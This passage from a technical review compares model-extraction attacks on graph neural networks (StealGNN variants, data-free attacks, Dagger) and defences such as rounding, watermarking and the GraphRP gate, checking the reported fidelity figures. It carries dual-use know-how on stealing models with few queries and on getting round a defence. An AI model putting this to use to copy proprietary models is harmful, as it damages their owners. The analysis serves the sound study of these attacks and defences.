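Another experiment compares sources of real data. With 1,000 queries from OGB-Arxiv, a GAT surrogate had an average fidelity of 82.9% on three academic test graphs. With 1,000 from Pubmed, its average was only 64.3%, lower than the 73.2% it had with 100 queries from OGB-Arxiv. GraphCLIP, the victim, had trained on both datasets. For this attacker, fidelity depended on how closely the queries resembled the test graphs, not on whether they came from the victim's training data.

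### Which comparisons isolate the effect of real data?

To isolate the effect of adding real data to generated queries, an experiment would have to keep the task, the victim's output and the number of queries the same. The comparisons above differ in how close they come:

| Comparison | Real data | Queries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE and MAZE-PD | None or 100 images | Equal at each budget | The critic |
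| StealGNN with nothing or half real | None, edges or features | Possibly unequal | Possibly the victim |
| MSA-AUD and real graphs only | Equal | 21 times as many for MSA-AUD | Altered copies |
| MSA-AUD and random graphs | Equal | Equal | How the attacker makes the graphs |
| GraphCLIP with all or some features | All, or 1% to 10% of features | Not stated | Filled-in features |
| GraphCLIP with OGB-Arxiv or Pubmed | Different sources | Equal | None |

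Only MAZE-PD meets the requirement, and it attacks image classifiers with soft labels. For graphs, StealGNN's half-real test comes closest. It suggests that real data helps where generated graphs fall well short of the real-data baseline, as on Amazon Computers, but adds little where they already match it.

Comparing fidelity across the studies would be misleading because the tasks differ too much. MSA-AUD's 72% on COIL-DEL is for classifying whole graphs into 100 classes, while StealGNN's 94% on Cora is for classifying nodes into seven. The GraphCLIP attacks differ again because they learn from embeddings.

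A better test would use Amazon Computers. An attacker could run StealGNN with a critic trained on 0, 20 or 200 real products and the edges among them, collecting 125,000 labels each time. Because the number of labels stays the same, any rise in accuracy between 0 and 200 products would come from the real data and the critic.

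## Do the results hold in independent tests and against defended models?

Two independent tests included versions of StealGNN and got opposite results. In the May 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, data-free attacks were among the best on most graphs. In September 2026, Song and colleagues reported that the data-free attack failed in their tests, so they gave it real data instead. The results probably differ partly because the attacks could use different amounts of the real graph.

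### Twelve attacks in four settings

Zhao and colleagues ran twelve attacks on ten graphs. Six are Attacks 0 to 5 of Wu and colleagues. The other six are CEGA, DeFazio and Ramesh's attack, the three data-free attacks (DFEA-I to DFEA-III), and Realistic, a 2024 attack that trains an extra model to reconstruct edges. The attacker gets 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the full query budget. Every attack runs in four settings, in which the attacker has real features and edges, only real features, only real edges, or neither.

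This table gives fidelity averaged over all five budgets and the seven graphs where linked nodes usually belong to the same class:

| Attack | Both | Features only | Edges only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | 83.8% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 19.6% |
| Attack-1 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 19.0% |
| Attack-2 | 74.7% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Attack-3 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 21.6% |
| Attack-4 | 78.5% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 16.2% |
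| Attack-5 | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.0% | 20.2% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh | 63.8% | 64.2% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CEGA | 83.1% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Realistic | 76.7% | 77.4% | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| DFEA-I | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| DFEA-II | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| DFEA-III | 89.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that strong attacks that use real data work almost as well without features or without edges, but fail when they have neither. Five of the nine attacks designed for real data fit this pattern. With neither, their fidelity falls to between 16% and 22%, compared with about 16% for random guessing on these seven graphs.

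On Cora, the collapse of Attack-1 was total. Its surrogate had an accuracy of 14.4% at every budget and a macro F1 of 3.6%. Macro F1 is an average over the classes of a score that combines precision (how many predictions of a class are right) with recall (how many members of the class the model finds). If a surrogate puts every paper in one class, and that class makes up 14.4% of the test set, its recall for the class is 1 and its precision is 0.144. The other six classes score zero, so the macro F1 is

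$$\frac{1}{7}\times\frac{2\times 0.144\times 1}{0.144+1} = 0.036.$$

This is exactly the published value, so the surrogate evidently predicted the same class for every paper.

The other four attacks designed for real data had about the same fidelity when the attacker had none. On Cora with the full budget, CEGA's fidelity was 93.7% with real features and edges and 93.5% with neither. Zhao and colleagues explain that CEGA can select its queries just as well from a synthetic graph, and that Realistic rebuilds the edges. If so, CEGA and Realistic are effective without real data, although their designers assumed the attacker would have it. Alternatively, the fourth setting may not remove all the real data these attacks use.

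The "edges only" column is also hard to explain, because Attack-0 did slightly better in the benchmark without real features than with them. A GCN has to learn which words indicate which research field, and an attacker without real features can train it only on invented features. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, Attack-2 was 9 to 25 points worse than Attack-0.

### Amazon Computers

StealGNN had the most trouble with Amazon Computers, so an independent result on that graph would be especially useful. These are the fidelities when the attacker has real features and edges, with standard deviations over three runs:

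| Attack | 5% of the budget | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | 51.0 ± 7.0 | 67.3 ± 3.1 | 80.5 ± 4.6 |
| Attack-1 | 41.5 ± 15.5 | 27.7 ± 14.0 | 56.3 ± 12.6 |
| Attack-2 | 51.0 ± 7.5 | 58.8 ± 6.0 | 68.3 ± 8.0 |
| Attack-3 | 53.8 ± 3.0 | 64.8 ± 5.5 | 79.5 ± 5.2 |
| Attack-4 | 38.4 ± 13.4 | 37.9 ± 12.6 | 83.7 ± 4.3 |
| Attack-5 | 61.3 ± 4.3 | 65.6 ± 6.4 | 76.3 ± 4.2 |
| DeFazio and Ramesh | 35.5 ± 17.8 | 25.7 ± 24.7 | 22.8 ± 11.8 |
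| CEGA | 36.0 ± 25.0 | 36.7 ± 23.0 | 54.1 ± 33.4 |
| Realistic | 64.5 ± 33.7 | 67.9 ± 45.4 | 67.0 ± 44.8 |
| DFEA-I | 67.5 ± 12.4 | 73.7 ± 18.1 | 55.8 ± 28.2 |
| DFEA-II | 43.9 ± 8.1 | 28.4 ± 20.5 | 28.4 ± 20.5 |
| DFEA-III | 72.9 ± 5.5 | 66.7 ± 14.2 | 82.1 ± 2.8 |

DFEA-III was the best attack at the smallest query budget and came within two points of the best attack at the largest budget. DFEA-I got worse with more queries, and its large standard deviation suggests that one run failed. Two runs at about 76% and one at 16% would give roughly those numbers.

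DFEA-II has the same mean and standard deviation at 10% and 100% of the budget. Its surrogates often predicted one class for every product. The fidelity of such a surrogate is the share of products that the victim puts in that class, and more queries don't change it.

The victims may have been unstable too. For Realistic, a mean of 67.0% with a standard deviation of 44.8 means two runs had very high fidelity and one had very low fidelity. This could happen if the victim also put nearly every product in a single class, because a surrogate that predicts only one class would then agree with it almost always or almost never.

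The benchmark's defence tests support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues protected GCN victims with seven defences, and the protected models were only 28.0% to 52.4% accurate on Amazon Computers. One defence returns only the top label instead of the probabilities, which can't change the accuracy, so that model must have been just 34.8% accurate without protection, compared with 80.6% for StealGNN's GCN victim.

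The victims in the attack tests were probably more accurate than that. Attack-5's surrogates averaged 79.3% accuracy over the seven graphs. Given the published results for four of those graphs, and assuming at most 80% on Pubmed and 96% on Amazon Photo, the surrogates must have reached at least 60% on Amazon Computers. Surrogates trained to copy victims with 35% accuracy would be unlikely to do that well. On OGB-Arxiv, however, the undefended victims were only 37.7% to 54.9% accurate, depending on the architecture, so a surrogate with high fidelity there is a close copy of a poor model.

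### Did the data-free attacks really use no real data?

The three DFEA attacks score almost the same in all four settings. This could be because they always generated their own graphs, as Zhao and colleagues describe, or because they received the same real data in every setting.

Song and colleagues describe the benchmark differently. They say that they followed its protocol when they had DFEA-II query the victim with real subgraphs.

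The results at small budgets also make it hard to believe that DFEA-II used only generated queries, at least if the budget counts nodes. On Cora, its fidelity was 79.9% with 5% of the budget. If the full budget is about 680 answers, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, 5% is 34 answers. Each hard label carries at most 2.81 bits, so 34 of them contain at most 96 bits about the victim. StealGNN's Type III attack collects about 125,000 answers. A surrogate trained on real papers might manage with 34, but one trained on invented papers would be unlikely to, because it would also have to learn from them which of 1,433 words matter. Alternatively, the benchmark may count a whole generated graph as one query.

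On Coauthor-CS, a network of computer scientists, DFEA-II reached 100.0% fidelity in all three runs with the full budget. Even the retrained image models of Jagielski and colleagues agreed only 93.4% of the time. Training on the victim's answers for the test nodes could produce perfect agreement, but the benchmark's protocol keeps query nodes and test nodes separate. Readers can't tell the cause from the scores alone, but they should be able to find it in the released code, which determines the graphs the attack sends.

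If the attacks are data-free as described, they are impressive. With 5% of the budget on Citeseer, DFEA-I had a fidelity of 80.5%, compared with 68.6% for CEGA, the best attack that used real data. They were also fast, taking 0.8 to 3.3 minutes with the full budget, while Realistic took 90 minutes to 16 hours.

### Why the benchmark is not a replication

DFEA-I to DFEA-III vary how the surrogate learns, not how the generator learns, so the benchmark can't show whether estimating the victim's gradient works or whether disagreement between two surrogates produces better queries.

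The set-ups also differ in the size of the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues give every surrogate 16 hidden units to compare all attacks on equal terms, but Zhuang and colleagues used 256 and got much worse results with 16. The benchmark also uses default settings for most attacks.

Zhao and colleagues did compare their results with the original ones on Cora:

| Benchmark attack | Fidelity | StealGNN result used for comparison | Fidelity |
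|---|---|---|---|
| DFEA-I | 90.2% | Random-graph baseline | 73.7% |
| DFEA-II | 96.8% | A Type II variant | 92.8% |
| DFEA-III | 92.7% | A Type III variant | 93.0% |

The last two pairs are close, but DFEA-I is compared with StealGNN's untrained control instead of its Type I attack. Zhao and colleagues also describe the Type II and III figures as results with a real graph, so agreement with those figures would be weak evidence about an attack without real data.

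Their summary of the data-free results doesn't match their tables either. It gives 77% to 99% fidelity for the three attacks on the seven graphs with the full budget, but the Amazon Computers table lists 55.8% for DFEA-I and 28.4% for DFEA-II.

The benchmark supports the more limited claim that an attack derived from StealGNN worked with small budgets in another group's implementation, on Cora, Citeseer and the two coauthor networks. It is unclear whether the attack worked without real data.

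### An attacker with 5% of the nodes

Song and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that earlier experiments gave attackers too much information. In their attack, Dagger, the attacker has the real features of 5% of the nodes and only the edges among those nodes. The victim model returns one hard label per node, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture.

Only about 0.25% of the edges remain under these conditions. This leaves about 13 citations among 135 papers on Cora and about 600 links among 687 products on Amazon Computers. The average product therefore has fewer than two neighbours instead of 36.

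Dagger's surrogate therefore classifies each node from its own features before it looks at any neighbours. An ordinary neural network turns the features into a vector *H*<sup>(0)</sup>, and the surrogate then mixes in the neighbours over several steps:

$$H^{(k)} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat A H^{(k-1)} + \alpha H^{(0)}.$$

If two linked papers have values 0.3 and 0.9, *α* = 0.2, and *Â* averages each paper with its neighbour, the average is 0.6. After one step, the values are 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. They move towards each other, but each paper keeps part of its original value. An isolated paper's only neighbour is itself, so its value never changes.

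To make up for the small number of answers, Dagger blends the vectors of pairs of nodes from different classes. If a blend is 70% of a node in class 1 and 30% of a node in class 2, the surrogate learns to give those classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Blending requires no queries. With a GAT victim on Cora, leaving it out lowered fidelity from 76.3% to 57.4%.

In a second phase, Dagger keeps the vectors fixed and retrains only the final classifier, showing it rare classes as often as common ones. It also adjusts each class's score according to how common that class was among the victim's answers. This matters because the victim's answers on such sparse graphs are spread very unevenly across classes. With a GAT victim on Amazon Computers, the most common class appeared about 70 times as often as the rarest.

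The table gives fidelity for GCN victims. All the attacks use hard labels, and Physics is the network of physicists from the CEGA experiments.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Amazon Computers | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic baseline | 27.3% | 39.2% | 43.3% | 50.6% |
| DFEA-II with real subgraphs | 29.6% | 52.2% | 84.4% | 93.9% |
| CEGA | 28.4% | 54.4% | 73.2% | 93.7% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh | 42.2% | 53.2% | 67.6% | 93.2% |
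| Attack-0 | 64.3% | 93.9% | 82.7% | 97.6% |
| Dagger | 73.7% | 91.7% | 87.4% | 97.2% |
| Answers used by Dagger | 135 | 985 | 687 | 1,724 |

Attack-0 was slightly better than Dagger on Pubmed and Physics, but it used 4 to 12 times as many answers across the four graphs.

Song and colleagues also varied the share of nodes from 1% to 20%. On Pubmed and Physics, Dagger was competitive at 1%, which is about 200 papers on Pubmed, and its curves flattened between 5% and 10%. On Cora and Amazon Computers, it gained more between 1% and 5%. So a small amount of real data can be enough for competitive extraction on some graphs, even with few edges and one hard label per node. However, these are percentages of all nodes, while StealGNN plots percentages of a much smaller training set. One percent of Pubmed is more than three times the 60 labelled papers that StealGNN counts as 100%.

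### Is the synthetic baseline data-free?

Song and colleagues' synthetic baseline copies its features from the real graph, although they describe it as requiring no real graph data. It draws rows at random from the real feature matrix, adds a little noise, and generates only the edges from scratch. To generate them, it divides the nodes into as many blocks as there are classes, then links two nodes with probability 0.3 if they are in the same block and 0.05 if they are not.

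The resulting surrogates failed the same way Attack-1 did without real data. With the GCN victim on Cora, accuracy was 26.57% in every run. Macro F1 was 6.00%, which is what the earlier formula gives for a surrogate that puts every paper in one class containing 26.57% of the test set. Scores for 11 of the 16 combinations of victim and dataset fit this pattern.

The edges probably caused the failure. On Cora, they give each node about 11 neighbours with unrelated features. Averaging these 12 unrelated values removes about 70% of the variation between nodes, and a second layer removes more. All the nodes then have similar representations, so the victim is likely to give most of them the same label.

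The baseline therefore tests real features with unsuitable edges, using only 135 answers on Cora, so it doesn't show that generated graphs fail. StealGNN's self-loop attack would avoid the problem of unsuitable edges because it doesn't mix features between nodes.

### The reported collapse

The only evidence against data-free extraction itself is a remark by Song and colleagues that the original data-free variant "suffers from prediction collapse", which is their reason for giving DFEA-II real subgraphs. They don't report how often the collapse happened, on which graphs, or how many queries the attack had. If the attack had only the 135 answers that the other attacks used on Cora, its failure would not be surprising, since a single StealGNN graph has 250 nodes.

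The report matches what Zhao and colleagues found for DFEA-II on Amazon Computers. A collapse is also plausible for a generator that isn't rewarded for covering every class. However, Song and colleagues took their baseline settings from the benchmark, so both reports may reflect the same faulty implementation. Neither group reports a collapse with Zhuang and colleagues' original code.

The two studies also differ in which graphs DFEA-II works well on. In the benchmark, it did well on Cora and badly on Amazon Computers. In Song and colleagues' tests, which used real subgraphs and a GCN victim, it reached 84.4% on Amazon Computers and 29.6% on Cora. If the density of Amazon Computers were the only cause of the poor benchmark result, DFEA-II should have done worse there than on Cora in both studies.

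### Did earlier attacks see the full graph?

CEGA's fidelity on Cora was 78.4% with the smallest budget in the benchmark, but only 28.4% in the experiments of Song and colleagues, who allowed it 133 answers. A possible reason, according to them, is that most public code for GNN extraction sends the victim the full graph and then returns only the answers for the nodes the attacker asked about.

Suppose the attacker holds one paper and none of the four papers it cites. A real service would have to classify that paper from its words alone. If the code runs the victim model on the full graph, the answer also reflects the four papers the attacker lacks, and is more likely to be correct.

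Song and colleagues measured the effect of edges by giving victim models isolated nodes, sparse subgraphs and the full graph. The victims were generally less accurate with fewer edges, though not always on Cora and Pubmed. Victims with different architectures also gave the same label less often, and some pairs matched on only 51% of isolated products from Amazon Computers.

The charge is serious for estimates of how much real data an attack needs, because an attack listed as using 5% of the nodes may have benefited from all of them. It applies mainly to attacks that query real nodes. Song and colleagues exempt some inductive attacks and don't apply it to StealGNN, whose generated graphs come with their own edges. Other differences between the studies, such as hard labels instead of soft ones, may also explain part of the gap for CEGA.

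### Noise and rounding

A provider could make the victim's answers less useful, for example by adding random noise to the probabilities. Such noise hardly affects StealGNN, which uses only the top label. If noise changes the probabilities from 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 to 0.07, 0.52 and 0.41, the top label is still class 2.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often noise left the labels of specially marked nodes unchanged. With a small amount of noise, the labels stayed the same 98.6% of the time on Cora and 89.2% on Amazon Computers. With four times as much noise, the rate was still 93.9% on Cora but fell to 55.3% on Amazon Computers. Noise strong enough to change labels can therefore interfere with a hard-label attack, but legitimate customers then get the changed labels too.

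Rounding also makes the service less useful to customers. A service that rounds to two bits can return only four values, say 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 would both become 0.33, and the customer could no longer tell which class is more likely. Zhao and colleagues found that rounding was the only defence in the benchmark that substantially lowered surrogate fidelity by altering only the returned answers. Accuracy for customers was 6 points lower on Cora and 15 points lower on Citeseer than with a service that returns only the top label. Returning only the top label avoids this loss, but StealGNN needs only that label.

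Watermarking trains the victim model to give secret answers on chosen inputs so that its owner can recognise a copy. It doesn't prevent extraction. Zhao and colleagues found that on Amazon Computers, all four watermarks verified perfectly on the protected model, but verification fell to between 0% and 59% on the surrogates.

### A defence aimed at unusual graphs

*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (August 2026) presents GraphRP, a defence that targets the queries instead of the answers. It gives normal predictions for graphs that resemble the victim's training data and misleading ones for graphs that don't, which may well include StealGNN's generated graphs.

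GraphRP summarises the structure of each incoming graph with three kinds of statistics. They are the number of edges at each node, how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and the largest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the graph is connected. It then measures the distance *d* from this summary to the nearest of several typical summaries from the private training data, and converts the distance into a number between 0 and 1:

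$$\alpha = \mathrm{Sigmoid}\big(\gamma\,(d-\tau)\big).$$

The threshold *τ* is the distance at which *α* is 0.5, and *γ* sets how sharply *α* changes around it. With *τ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 10, a familiar graph at a distance of 0.2 gets *α* = 0.05, and an unusual one at 0.9 gets *α* = 0.98.

Each layer of the victim then adds a learned disturbance to the node values *H*:

$$\tilde H = H + \alpha\,\lambda\tanh(\delta).$$

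The numbers *δ* set the direction of the disturbance, and *λ* limits its size. If the full disturbance is 0.3 and a node's value is 0.40, the value becomes 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.415 for the familiar graph and 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.694 for the unusual one. The larger change can alter the final label, so this defence can work against hard-label attacks.

The provider keeps the victim's original weights and trains only the additions. One part of the loss rewards correct answers on the private data. Another penalises answers on a separate collection of unusual graphs if they are too close to the original model's.

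The experiments cover graph classification, where each query is a whole graph. The attacker uses soft labels and KnockoffNet, a method that queries with existing data instead of training a generator. This table compares the accuracy of two types of surrogate with what legitimate users get:

| Dataset | GraphSAGE surrogate, without and with GraphRP | GIUNET surrogate, without and with GraphRP | Victim, without and with GraphRP |
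|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 76.5%, 60.3% | 93.4%, 78.2% | 94.5%, 93.2% |
| ENZYMES | 56.1%, 36.4% | 68.5%, 57.5% | 66.3%, 64.7% |
| NCI1 | 63.5%, 52.1% | 78.7%, 65.6% | 84.5%, 81.6% |

GraphRP reduced surrogate accuracy by 11 to 20 points in these six cases, more than any of the five other defences compared. With hard labels, the GraphSAGE surrogate's accuracy on MUTAG fell by a similar amount, from 73.5% to 57.2%. On NCI1, which has two classes, the GraphSAGE surrogate did little better than random guessing. The GIUNET surrogate still reached 65.6%, so the protection depends on which model the attacker trains.

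Legitimate users lost 1.3 to 3.0 points of accuracy on the four datasets tested (the fourth is PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs), and predictions took about 7% longer. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* reports a loss of under 2%, but the loss on NCI1 was larger. The gate also wrongly treats up to 6% of ordinary queries as suspicious, and customers with unusual but genuine graphs are the most likely to get a misleading answer without knowing it.

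In one test against the defence, an attacker trained a generator to imitate the structural statistics of the private data, which raised the surrogate's accuracy on MUTAG only from 60.3% to 61.5%. Mixing 10% of the private data into the queries raised it to 63.6%. Without the defence, the corresponding accuracies were 78.1% and 81.7%.

The paper also proves a lower bound on how much worse the surrogate's loss is than the victim's. The bound is

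$$S - 2M\cdot \mathrm{TV},$$

where *S* measures how strongly the disturbance affects the victim on the attacker's graphs, *M* is the largest possible loss, and TV is the difference between the distributions of private and attacking graphs. TV is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. For generated graphs unlike any private graph, TV is close to 1, and the bound is positive only if *S* is greater than 2*M*. The theorem therefore promises least for the queries that the gate should detect most easily.

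That leaves the experiments as the main evidence, and they don't closely match StealGNN's setting. StealGNN attacks node classification and link prediction, where a customer may submit a single new node with a few neighbours. It isn't clear that the gate could distinguish such a query from an attack. StealGNN's graphs with only self-loops should be easy to recognise, because none of their nodes are linked to each other. Its other graphs might not be, because the gate uses only the edges, not the features.
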